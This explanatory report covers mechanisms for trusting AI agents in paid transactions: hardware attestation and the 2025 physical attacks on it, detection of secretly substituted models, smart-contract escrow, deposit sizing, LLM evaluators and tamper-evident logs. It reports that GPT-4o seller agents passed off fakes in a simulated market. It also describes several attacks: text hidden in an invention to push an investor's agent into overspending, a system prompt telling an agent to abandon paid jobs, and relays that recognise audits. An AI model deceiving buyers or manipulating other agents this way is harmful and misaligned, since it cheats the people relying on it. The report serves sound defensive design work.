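| Verdict | The verifier checks the certificate, signature and nonce, and compares the hashes | Verifier |
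| Decision | The buyer decides whether the verdict is good enough to pay 100 in advance | Relying party |

The machine measures its software in layers. In one of Birkholz and colleagues' examples, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, and the bootloader then hashes the operating system's core. A program can't be trusted to measure itself, because a malicious one could report a legitimate program's hash. Nothing measures the first layer, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it.

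The nonce prevents the seller from replaying an old quote. It shows that the hardware signed the quote recently, but the hashes inside may date from when the machine started. If an attacker has taken over the program since then, the quote may not show it.

A seller could also forward the nonce to another machine that runs the expected code and present that machine's quote as its own. To prevent this, the protected program can create a key pair and include the public key in the quote. The buyer then encrypts its messages with that key, so only the program can read them.

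The buyer can act as its own verifier or use an outside one. In Birkholz and colleagues' passport model, the seller obtains a verdict from a verifier once and shows it to many buyers. In the background-check model, each buyer forwards the seller's evidence to a verifier. A passport saves time, but the seller may have changed its software since the verifier issued it.

### What the measurement has to cover

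Intel's SGX protects part of a single application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. NVIDIA offers similar protection, which it calls confidential computing, on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. A language model usually runs on both CPUs and GPUs, so the verifier needs evidence from both.

A hash of the model alone says little about an agent, whose behaviour also depends on everything around the model.

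| Part of the agent | What it affects | Why a measurement may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's abilities and habits | If they are secret, the hash identifies a file that the buyer cannot examine |
| Serving code | Which model gets each request, and how it picks its words | Outsiders may be unable to match the hash to readable source code |
| System prompt | The agent's standing instructions | The operator can supply it after start-up and keep it private |
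| Tools | What the agent can look up, buy or send | They often run on other companies' machines |
| Memory | What the agent carries over from earlier jobs | It keeps changing, so nobody can publish a fixed reference value |

Commercial clouds leave gaps even below the level of the agent. An engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that relies on protected hardware, reviewed these clouds in the first half of 2026 in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Google signs and publishes the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines, but not the source code, so customers can confirm that they have Google's file but cannot read what it does. The host machine also supplies tables that describe the hardware and contain small programs for the customer's operating system to run, and Google publishes no signed reference values for these tables. On a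 machine with AMD's protection, the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced an attack that used such tables to read and alter protected memory.

On Microsoft's Azure, the processor measures a layer of Microsoft software, which then manages the measurements of the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published that layer's source code, but customers cannot confirm that the running version matches it.

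### Catching a cheaper model

Attestation could expose a provider that secretly runs a smaller model than it promised, or the promised model with less precise weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether customers could detect these substitutions without special hardware.

- **Writing style.** Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that could tell different models' text apart about 98% of the time. On text from a model and its less precise version, the classifiers' accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.
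- **Statistical comparison.** An auditor can compare many answers with answers from a genuine copy. When the less precise version supplied 20% of the answers, the test raised the alarm no more often than it would for an honest provider.
- **Benchmarks.** The less precise version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a standard knowledge test, and the original scored 78.2%. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.
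- **Token probabilities.** The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words are a much more sensitive sign of which weights it has. But the auditor needs its own copy of the model, and 4 of the 11 providers surveyed disclosed no probabilities.

Honest providers can fail such tests too. Cai and colleagues set two models to always pick the most likely word, but the outputs of several commercial services never exactly matched those of the researchers' own copies in 100 queries. They attribute the differences to hardware and serving software.

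Judging by the two Llama scores, the substitution that is hardest to detect may also do the least harm. A much weaker substitute can do more. Suppose the promised model does the prepaid job properly 80% of the time and costs the seller 60 to run, while a smaller one succeeds 60% of the time and costs 20. On average, the buyer gains 12 from the first and loses 16 from the second. A seller that uses the smaller model for one job in five saves an average of 8 per job and cuts the buyer's average gain from 12 to 6.4. Because the buyer still profits on average, it may never suspect the substitution.

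*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test for this kind of mixing by relays, intermediaries that pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. The auditor builds a fingerprint of each model from a reference service, then uses the fingerprints to detect and identify a substitute and estimate what share of the answers it supplied. The benchmark covers 16 models from 10 families. The method still depends on access to a genuine version of the model, and a relay that detects an audit could use the genuine model for those requests.

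Cai and colleagues regard protected hardware as the most robust remedy. They ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without protection. Protection reduced the number of tokens produced per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. Solberg's proofs of inference, by comparison, took at least 41 times as long as computing the answer. But providers choose whether to offer attestation, and one that cheats has no reason to offer it unless customers start to avoid providers that don't.

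### Inspecting an invention and forgetting it

Attestation also makes new kinds of bargain possible. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot judge an invention without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay for it after seeing it. Inventors may therefore keep their ideas to themselves. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting two AI agents examine the invention inside protected hardware.

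1. The inventor gives its agent the invention, and the investor gives its agent a budget.
2. Inside the protected hardware, the inventor's agent reveals the invention and the two agents bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either refuses or time runs out, the program deletes everything.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 to the inventor alone. Without protection, the inventor doesn't disclose it and keeps the 40, and the investor gets nothing. With protection, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the investor pays 70 for something worth 100, and each side ends up 30 better off.

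A zero-knowledge proof could show that the invention has some property without revealing the rest, but the investor would have to know which properties to ask about. In Stephenson and colleagues' example, a buyer who wants a forklift gets proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds using very little gasoline, but the product is an elephant. The proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, just learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped a rival programme.

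The investor's agent may overpay by mistake, but its budget limits how much it can lose. In one version of the model, inventions are worth between 0 and 1 and the inventor receives 60% of the value. The investor still profits on average with payment errors of up to nearly 0.6 with a budget cap, and up to 0.4 without one. These errors are random, but an inventor could deliberately hide text in the invention's description that persuades the investor's agent to spend its whole budget. The cap would still limit the loss, but such attacks would not average out as random errors do.

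*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) notes that the scheme's guarantees depend on both the hardware and the program running in it being secure. Stephenson and colleagues allow for imperfect hardware by splitting the secret among machines from different providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If each breach has a chance *p* of detection and each colluding provider then pays a penalty *C*, stealing a secret is unprofitable when its value is at most

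*kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)/(1 − *p*)^*k*.

With three providers, a penalty of 100 and a 50% chance of detecting each breach, a secret worth up to 2,100 is safe. If the chance of detection is 5%, the limit falls to about 50. Splitting the secret also stops protecting it when the agents read the invention to judge it, because one machine must then hold the whole text. Secure multiparty computation avoids this, but it is slow for language models.

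### The physical attacks of 2025

Chip makers have not always been clear about whether their protection works against someone who can open up the machine. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), NVIDIA claimed that its technology protected against "anyone with physical access to the servers". In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks that someone with such access could carry out, each by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory.

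| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attacked | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with newer DDR5 memory |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Time needed | Not given | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Effect on attestation | Broke AMD's attestation on fully patched machines | Extracted a key that can sign forged quotes | Extracted keys and forged a quote that passed at Intel's highest trust level |

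Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Its cost comes from KU Leuven, and SecurityWeek quotes the team on its effect. The figures for WireTap and the time for TEE.fail come from the Ritual engineer's review.

All three attacks exploit a weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. As *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains, encrypting the same data with the same key always gives the same result, so an attacker can recognise or replay the encrypted data without breaking the encryption. Designers could avoid this by adding randomness.

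Losing a signing key is worse than losing one machine's data, because whoever has the key can sign any measurements they like. The forged TEE.fail quote, for example, contained nonsensical measurements. The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private, and received the secret seed given to the network's members. The Hacker News (2025) reports that keys extracted with TEE.fail also let attackers run AI workloads without any protection while appearing to use NVIDIA's confidential computing.

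Intel acknowledged that Battering RAM and WireTap can expose SGX attestation keys. But both Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to stop, and AMD planned no firmware updates. Intel can often block software attacks with an update, but an update can't change how its processors encrypt memory, so affected machines will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

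The companies that rely on the hardware changed more than the hardware did. The Ritual engineer found that every blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to afterwards. A valid quote was no longer enough on its own, because it does not show where the machine is. Anyone can run Google's published firmware on a suitable machine in a basement and produce a quote that appears to come from Google's data centre.

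Intel has therefore designed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. In the first half of 2026 the tools for it were not yet available, and AMD had announced nothing similar. The endorsement uses a data format that was still an internet draft early that year, according to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to check that a given provider controls its machines, which is hard to do for large numbers of machines.

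### Whom the buyer has to trust

Attestation lets the buyer check which code the seller runs without relying on the seller's word, but the buyer has to trust at least three other parties.

One is the manufacturer, which must protect its keys and certify only genuine chips. The Ritual engineer speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell. If they do, a government could secretly order them to hand over the keys. It would also need access to the cloud to read a customer's data, but it may be able to compel the cloud provider too.

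The buyer must also trust whoever holds the machine. If the seller owns the server, the party the buyer wants protection from is also the one best placed to attack the hardware. If the amounts in the prepaid job are in dollars, a seller that saves $40 a job by running the smaller model would recover the $1,000 cost of the attack equipment after 25 jobs. A server in a large company's guarded data centre is safer, as long as the buyer can confirm that it is there and that the company is not helping the seller.

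The buyer also relies on the publisher of the reference value. A match is useful only if someone has examined the hashed program and can show that its source code produces that hash. If the seller publishes the reference value for its own secret program, a match shows only that the seller has not switched programs.

Using several operators helps with some of these risks but not others. If three operators run the same job and one is honest, a difference in their results can expose the other two. But if all three hold the same secret, any of them can leak it.

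### Same weights, different instructions

Suppose two sellers run the same public model with the same serving code on protected hardware. One seller uses the system prompt to instruct its agent to finish every job it accepts, while the other instructs its agent to stop work once the buyer has paid. If the measurement covers only the weights and the serving code, both sellers produce the same hashes and get the same verdict.

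Buyers that treated the two sellers as one agent would judge both by their combined record. If the first seller delivers 95% of the time, the second 45%, and both do equally many jobs, that record approaches 70%. This is just below the 71% needed for the prepaid job, so buyers would refuse both, although hiring the first would gain them 33 a job.

A short instruction can override what a model learned in training. Cai and colleagues gave Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models a system prompt saying they were Meta's LLaMA. All three became much less likely to identify themselves correctly, though some answers still contradicted the prompt.

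Birkholz and colleagues allow evidence to include configuration data, so the serving code could hash the system prompt and add the result to the quote. The two sellers would then have different hashes. But a hash does not reveal the prompt's contents, and an honest seller may want to keep the prompt private because it contains, for example, the lowest price the agent may accept. An auditor could read the prompt and publish its hash as a reference value. The seller could also publish its rules for treating customers and keep only its prices secret, but the secret part might then contain an instruction to ignore the rules.

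Even a buyer that can read the whole prompt cannot work out from the weights what the agent will do, but it can run the same public model with the same prompt and tools on its own test jobs. Attestation gives the buyer reason to expect similar results from the seller, and to combine the records of sellers whose complete configurations match. This makes it practical to follow Sun and colleagues' rule that evidence of ability should apply only to an agent's current configuration. But the tests may not resemble the real job, prompt injection can still redirect the agent halfway through, and the seller may change the code later.

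The operator can also interfere with an agent that intends to keep its promises. It can switch the machine off, block the agent's messages, or restore an earlier copy of its memory so that the agent forgets what it promised. If the key to an account exists only inside the protected program, the operator cannot spend the money without going through the agent, unless it breaks the hardware's security. It can still stop the agent from spending the money.

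## Smart contracts and collateral

An operator can stop even an honest agent from paying what it owes. The buyer and seller can reduce this risk by putting money out of their reach before the job starts, under rules that determine who gets it afterwards.

They could instead rely on a court, but a judge acts only after someone has broken a promise. A cheated buyer in the prepaid job must find the seller, prove the breach and collect the money. If this costs more than 100, the seller can ignore the threat of a lawsuit.

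A program can carry out some promises without a judge. In the 1990s the computer scientist and legal scholar Nick Szabo named such programs "smart contracts". He described the vending machine as a primitive example, because it gives a snack to anyone who inserts the coins. He added that the machine should hold less money than the cost of breaking into it. Most smart contracts today are programs on a blockchain that hold assets and move them by fixed rules.

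Collateral is an asset that a party loses if it breaks a promise. It gives a seller a financial reason to deliver, but it doesn't carry out the delivery, as a vending machine does. Either a smart contract or a bank can hold the collateral.

### Swapping coins between two blockchains

Smart contracts work best when everything they need to check is already on a blockchain. Suppose Alice has 100 coins on one blockchain and wants to exchange them for Bob's 100 coins on another. Neither wants to send first. An atomic swap lets them trade without a middleman.

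1. Alice picks a long random secret and calculates its hash. She locks her coins in a contract that pays Bob if he supplies the secret within 48 hours, and otherwise refunds her.
2. Bob sees the locked coins and copies the hash. He locks his own coins in a contract on the other blockchain, which pays Alice if she supplies the secret within 24 hours, and otherwise refunds him.
3. Alice claims Bob's coins, which makes the secret public.
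4. Bob reads the secret and uses it to claim Alice's coins.

| Who stops | Result |
|---|---|
| Bob, after step 1 | Alice gets her coins back after 48 hours |
| Alice, after step 2 | Bob gets his coins back after 24 hours, and Alice gets hers after 48 |
| Bob, after step 3 | Alice gets Bob's coins, and her own after 48 hours |

Bob therefore has to stay online to complete step 4. The deadlines differ to give him time for it. If both contracts expired after 48 hours, Alice could claim Bob's coins in the last minute and take her refund before he could use the secret.

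Alice has an advantage even if the swap works as designed, because she can wait almost 24 hours before deciding whether to complete it. Suppose the value of Bob's coins is equally likely to rise or fall by 10 in this time. If Alice completes the swap only when they have risen, she gains 5 on average at Bob's expense. As with sealed offers, a deposit that she loses if she backs out would remove this advantage.

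### The oracle problem

The contracts in an atomic swap only have to check that a secret matches a hash, but the prepaid job needs a check on whether the seller did good work. The seller could encrypt its finished report and use the same kind of lock to swap the key for the buyer's 100. The buyer would be sure to get the key, but the decrypted report might be nonsense.

If a fixed rule determines whether the work is correct, as in sorting records, the contract can apply that rule or check a proof. For other work, the contract needs an oracle, which is a person, vote or device that reports what happened outside the blockchain. In *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, Schwartzbach (2020) points out that no program can rigorously determine even whether a physical item reached the buyer.

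An oracle does much the same job as a judge, and using a smart contract does not make its verdict more accurate. The contract's main advantage over a court is that it already holds the money, so the winner doesn't have to find the loser and make it pay.

### Payment and escrow for agents

Three standards for agent payments partly address this problem. In x402, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent sends a signed payment to get what it asked for. AP2 adds signed mandates from the principal. In ERC-8183, a draft standard for Ethereum, a contract holds the buyer's payment in escrow until someone approves the work.

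| Standard | What it establishes | Who judges the work |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | The agent authorised this payment | Nobody |
| AP2 | The principal authorised this purchase | Nobody |
| ERC-8183 | An evaluator approved the work | An evaluator that the buyer chooses and that need not post a deposit |

Sun and colleagues ran the x402 reference software on a local test blockchain. By default, the software lets a service act on a request before the payment has gone through. In both tests where they made the payment fail at that point, the service had already carried out the request, although it withheld its response. Requiring payment first protected the service but moved the risk to the buyer, which paid and received nothing in both tests where the service failed.

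One test of ERC-8183 used document tasks that a program could check. Some test cases were set up with an evaluator that approved bad work, rejected good work or stayed silent, so the figures show that the contract permits these failures but not how often they happen in practice.

| Who can trigger payment | Bad work paid for | Good work paid for |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, at its own discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
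| The evaluator, if the work passes an automatic check | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| Anyone, including the seller, if the work passes the check | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The automatic check stopped payment for bad work, but it did not help a seller whose evaluator never responded. ERC-8183 lets the buyer take a refund once the job expires, which leaves the seller unpaid for work that cost it 60. Letting the seller trigger the check before the deadline solved this problem. No such check exists for a persuasive report, so the seller has to depend on the evaluator's judgement.

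### How large the deposit must be

Suppose the seller in the prepaid job must first post a deposit *D*, which it forfeits with probability *p* if it cheats and probability *q* if it is honest. On average an honest seller earns 40 − *qD* and a cheat earns 100 − *pD*, so honesty is at least as profitable when

*D* ≥ 60/(*p* − *q*).

If the evaluator catches half of all cheats and wrongly convicts one honest seller in twenty, the deposit *D* must be about 133, which is more than the price of the job. A deposit of 60 would be enough only if the evaluator never made mistakes.

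The deposit must also leave an honest seller enough profit to take the job. With *D* at 133, wrongful convictions cost an honest seller 6.7 on average, which reduces its profit from 40 to 33.3. At a price of 100, the smallest deposit that deters cheating leaves an honest seller with a profit only if *q* is less than 0.4*p*, meaning that the evaluator convicts honest sellers less than 40% as often as it convicts cheats. If *q* is higher than that, any deposit large enough to deter cheating also drives honest sellers away.

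Evaluators built on language models may not meet this condition. Sun and colleagues had models grade existing answers to 120 requests, which people had already rated for helpfulness. By those ratings, 48 answers were good enough to approve and 72 were not. The last two columns apply the deposit formula to the results, treating every failure to approve as a conviction and assuming a cheat can produce a poor answer for free.

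| Evaluator | Poor answers approved | Good answers not approved | Deposit needed | Honest seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 of 72 | 4 of 48 | 480 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 of 72 | 17 of 48 | 234 | −43 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 of 72 | 19 of 48 | 176 | −30 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 of 72 | 25 of 48 | 234 | −82 |

The stricter models caught more poor answers but also rejected more good ones, and an honest seller would not make a profit under any of the four. The test was hard because the sample included many borderline answers. A model would probably be much better at detecting that a seller had delivered nothing.

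Some verdicts never reached the contract because the evaluator model had not put its score in the required format. Extracting the scores from these replies turned 91 refunds into 67 payments and 24 explicit rejections. A seller could therefore lose its payment through an evaluator's formatting mistake.

### Committees of evaluators

Using several evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. In a test by Sun and colleagues, adding a third model to a pair reduced the number of poor answers approved from 17 to 13 when approval had to be unanimous, but doubled it to 34 when a majority was enough.

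They also give a formula for how much a larger committee can help. If *n* evaluators are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average error is the same as for

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, ten evaluators are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. Agents that share a model or a source of information may well have errors this closely correlated.

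A cheat could also bribe the evaluators. An evaluator with no deposit might accept any bribe worth more than its future fees. Suppose payment requires two approvals, a cheat would gain 100 from a false verdict, and an evaluator that approves bad work loses its deposit half the time. The cheat must compensate each evaluator for an expected loss of half its deposit, so each deposit must exceed 100 to make bribing both unprofitable. If evaluators lose money only for false approvals, however, their safest course is to reject everything.

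### Sellers without capital

An honest, skilled seller may be unable to raise the 133 deposit. Escrow reduces the deposit to 33, because a seller that fails to get approval also loses the buyer's payment of 100 held in escrow. But the seller must now pay the 60 for the work from its own funds, whereas in the original job it could use the buyer's money.

Dividing the job into stages also reduces the deposit needed. If the seller does a tenth of the work at a time and the buyer pays 10 for each stage, cheating on a stage gains only 6, and a deposit of 13 is enough. Staging suits translating a long document better than designing a bridge, since half a bridge design is worth little to the buyer. A richer party could also post the deposit for a fee, as members of the New York diamond club did when they guaranteed an outsider's debts.

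If locking up money costs 10% per job, a deposit of 133 costs the seller 13.3 and reduces its profit from 33.3 to 20. A cheating seller pays the same while it waits for the verdict, so the necessary deposit does not change, but fewer honest sellers will find the job worth taking. Sellers will therefore want to use one deposit to back many jobs. This is dangerous for buyers, because a seller that cheats on ten jobs at once gains 600 and loses at most 133.

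### False claims and deposits from both sides

A buyer that receives the forfeited deposit has a reason to complain about good work. If the evaluator upholds one false complaint in ten, each false complaint earns the buyer 13.3 on average. The contract can remove this incentive by charging the buyer for each complaint that fails. A charge of about 15 makes false complaints unprofitable, and a buyer that was cheated still gains by complaining.

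Schwartzbach's contract requires deposits from both sides, but only if there is a dispute.

1. The buyer puts 100 in escrow and the seller delivers the work outside the blockchain.
2. The buyer either accepts the work, which releases the money, or disputes it and adds a deposit.
3. The seller either gives up, so that the buyer gets everything back, or contests the dispute with an equal deposit.
4. An arbiter names the honest party, which gets the 100 and its own deposit. The loser's deposit pays for the arbiter's time.

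The deposit must be large enough to deter a dishonest seller from contesting a fair dispute, but small enough that an honest seller will contest an unfair one. If the price is 100 and the arbiter is wrong with probability *e*, the deposit must lie between 100*e*/(1 − *e*) and 100(1 − *e*)/*e*. This range is about 11 to 900 at an error rate of 10% and about 67 to 150 at 40%, and it disappears at 50%. A deposit equal to the price works for any arbiter that is right more than half the time.

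If everyone behaves as the model predicts, disputes never happen, so neither party has to lock up a deposit and nobody has to pay the arbiter. But an honest seller that has spent its money on the work may not be able to raise a deposit before the deadline, and it then loses by default. A rich buyer could target such sellers.

In 2019 Aditya Asgaonkar and Bhaskar Krishnamachari proposed a smart contract for selling digital goods that takes deposits from both buyer and seller at the start. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a simplified version in which the seller publishes the file's hash. If the buyer rejects the file, the contract hashes it and compares the result with the published hash, and whoever was wrong loses their deposit. The contract needs no arbiter, but the buyer has to know in advance that the hash belongs to a file it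 wants. That is possible for a copy of a known film but not for a report that nobody has written yet.

### Hostages and price premiums

Economists studied collateral long before smart contracts. In 1983 Oliver Williamson compared it to the exchange of hostages between kings. A hostage should be valuable to the side that gives it but worthless to the side that holds it, because otherwise the holder may find an excuse to keep it. Money is poor collateral by this standard, since the same sum is worth as much to the holder as to the giver.

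A contract can prevent the buyer from profiting from a false complaint by destroying the forfeited deposit instead of paying it to the buyer. But then the buyer gets no compensation for a real loss and may not bother to complain. If the price is held in escrow, the prospect of a refund can give the buyer a reason to complain.

Proof-of-stake blockchains destroy deposits as a form of slashing, the automatic forfeiture of a deposit after proven misconduct. For example, a participant loses money if it signs two conflicting blocks. The two signatures prove the offence, so no oracle has to judge it. But honest operators have lost deposits by accidentally running the same key on two machines. Agents could make the same mistake because they are easy to copy.

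Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler described another form of security in 1981. If buyers pay a price well above a seller's costs, the seller has future profits to lose by cheating, as in the repeated prepaid job. Such profits attract competitors, and Klein and Leffler argued that sellers compete for them by spending on things like logos and advertising. This spending is also a kind of collateral, because it loses its value if customers leave.

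A price premium suits a seller that has no money for a deposit but expects many future jobs. Buyers pay the premium on every job, whereas an honest seller usually gets its deposit back. A deposit also deters cheating in a single deal or on the last job, where a premium does not.

### Errors in contracts and oracles

Szabo's condition was that a machine should hold less money than it would cost to break into it. The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, held about $150 million in 2016. Its flawed code sent money before reducing the recipient's balance, so a recipient that was itself a program could request another withdrawal before the balance changed. In June an attacker used such a program to withdraw repeatedly against the same balance and took about $60 million.

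The contract ran as written, but its code did not do what the investors thought it did. Most of Ethereum's users agreed to change the blockchain's rules to return the money. Others refused and kept using the old version as Ethereum Classic. The investors got their money back only because people overrode the program, and later users of smaller contracts could not expect the same help.

Language models have made such flaws cheaper to find. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic reported a test of ten models on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together the models produced working attacks on about half of them. The models' training data may have included reports of the older attacks, so the researchers also had two models examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. These models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated theft. Running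 one of them, GPT-5, cost $3,476, so the attack was barely profitable, but current models are much more capable. Owners can use the same tools to check a contract before putting money in it, which is important because they may be unable to correct it once it is running.

A flawless contract can still pay the wrong party if its oracle is wrong. The betting site Polymarket settles disputed bets through UMA, an oracle that relies on holders of a digital token to vote on what happened. In March 2025, UMA's voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with Donald Trump, although Ukraine and the United States had not yet signed one. The market had about $7 million in trading volume. Critics accused one large holder of casting about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its guidance but refused to refund the losers.

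It is disputed whether this was a deliberate attack or a bad decision by regular voters. UMA penalises voters in the minority, so a voter who expects a large token holder to choose the wrong answer does best to vote the same way. Peer prediction has the same weakness.

### When the power to commit hurts others

Smart contracts also let agents make credible threats. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a contract as a way for an agent to give up some of its own options, which is commitment in Schelling's sense.

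Landis and Schwartzbach give an extreme example in which one player has a coin and another has a nuclear bomb that would destroy them both. Normally the first player keeps the coin, because the second would never carry out a threat to set off the bomb. But if the second player first deploys a contract that will set off the bomb unless the first player hands over the coin, the first player's best choice is to do so.

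The same kind of threat can defeat the contract in which both sides leave deposits. Suppose a file costs 100 and is worth 140 to the buyer, and each side deposits 30. The seller deploys a second contract that will send the wrong file unless the buyer commits to rejecting the right one. If the buyer refuses, it gets its money back but gains nothing, so it does better to comply and get the file, even though losing its deposit cuts its gain from 40 to 10.

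The attack works only if the buyer can make binding commitments too. The seller receives the price either way, so it gains nothing from the attack, and Landis and Schwartzbach have to assume that a party prefers to harm the other when doing so loses it nothing. In the simplified contract, a deposit above 40 would prevent the attack, but in the original version the seller can make the threat with a deposit of any size. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that Schwartzbach's contract resists such threats, whichever side commits first.

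In theory, other attacks are more profitable. Landis and Schwartzbach show how an Ethereum user could get a transaction into the next block for almost nothing by making other users enter a lottery for the remaining space. The users benefit at the expense of whoever assembles the blocks. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023) similarly finds that bidders who can commit by contract may end up colluding against the auctioneer without arranging to.

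Commitment can also benefit everyone. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that players who commit to reactions, such as "I will invest if you do", can reach efficient outcomes that would not be stable without the contract. Escrow for the prepaid job uses commitment this way, but its designer must also consider what other contracts the parties might deploy. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that the outcome of such contracts can be computed quickly when there are two players with one contract each who can see all of each other's moves, but that the computation is infeasible in general.

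### Ratings and warrants in a simulated market

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested collateral in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality product cost $2 to make, sold for $3 and was worth $4 to the buyer. A seller made $4 by selling a genuine high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality, in which case the buyer lost $4.

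In one version of the market, buyers had only ratings. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, a promise backed by $8 that they would forfeit if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. A challenge cost $1. A seller gains $2 by cheating instead of selling a real high-quality product, and an honest seller never loses its warrant, so by the deposit formula, $8 is enough to deter cheating if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

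The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

With ratings alone, 17% of the products that sellers advertised as high-quality were fakes, compared with 4% with warrants. Buyers and sellers were both better off with warrants because sellers made more of the products that buyers valued most.

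The penalties themselves do not seem to explain this. The 14 deceptive sales in the market with warrants earned sellers $84, exactly $6 each. Unless the totals leave out the penalties, no seller lost a warrant. Deceptive sellers either didn't offer warrants or sold to buyers that didn't challenge them. The threat of losing a warrant may have kept the other sellers honest, but they may also have responded to their instructions, which described the warrant system and stressed its penalties.

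The market also made cheating easy. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. Ratings might have worked better if buyers had been more selective. Challenges always revealed the truth, so the oracle problem did not arise.

The results also varied widely between set-ups. In another part of the study, Lei and colleagues posted messages to sellers about rising fees, a price war or unpaid debts. Sellers with ratings alone then made only 7 to 10 deceptive sales per run, fewer than sellers with warrants had made in the main comparison. Warrants reduced deceptive sales to none under rising fees and 1 under debts, but only from 9.8 to 8 in a price war. It is hard to tell why the figures changed so much between set-ups, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether sellers could communicate in the main comparison.

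GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was instructed only to maximise its profit and was not good at it. A seller could have made $54 a round by spending its whole budget on fakes, but with ratings alone the average seller made about $12, less than the $16 it could have earned by honestly selling high-quality products. A more capable model might deceive much more often, and might also notice that it could sell fakes without a warrant as long as buyers kept buying them.

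## Accountability: tamper-evident logs and records that cannot be denied

An evaluator can judge a seller only from the evidence it has. If good records let the evaluator catch 90% of cheats instead of 50%, and wrongly convict 1% of honest sellers instead of 5%, the deposit needed in the prepaid job falls from about 133 to about 67.

Useful evidence has four properties, and a record can have any of the first three without the one below it in the table.

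| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the record | A seller's log of ten deliveries is unaltered, but the seller never entered the job it failed |
| Completeness | The record leaves nothing out | A buyer's log contains every message, but the seller's messages are unsigned, so the seller can claim the buyer invented them |
| Non-repudiation | The author cannot credibly deny the record | A key signed the promise to deliver, but nobody knows who holds the key |
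| Attribution | The record leads to someone answerable | A registered company has acknowledged the key as its own |

A digital signature does not fully prevent denial, because the signer can claim that its key was stolen. Parties can agree that each is bound by everything its key signed before it reported a theft. They then need reliable dates, since a signer can write any date in a document.

### Hash chains

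Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to date documents that would resist false dates even if the dating service helped the cheat. In one of their methods, a customer sends the service a document's hash, so the service never sees the document itself. The service then links the requests together in a hash chain, in which

new link = hash(previous link, hash of new entry).

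As in a blockchain, altering an old entry changes every later link. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it among old entries, and the recalculated links would no longer match those that other customers already hold.

If an auditor knows only the latest link in a hash chain, the logger must supply the hash of every entry after the one being checked. In a log of 1,048,576 entries, proving that a single entry halfway along belongs there takes about 524,000 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 17 MB.

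### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter. Suppose a log of the prepaid job has four entries: the offer, the acceptance, the payment and the delivery. The logger builds the tree as follows.

1. It hashes the entries separately to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It hashes *a* and *b* together to get *e*, and *c* and *d* together to get *f*.
3. It hashes *e* and *f* together to get the root, which it signs and publishes.

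The logger proves that the payment, the third entry, is in the log by supplying *d* and *e*. The auditor hashes the payment to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *f*, and combines *e* with *f*. If the result matches the signed root, the payment is in the log. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

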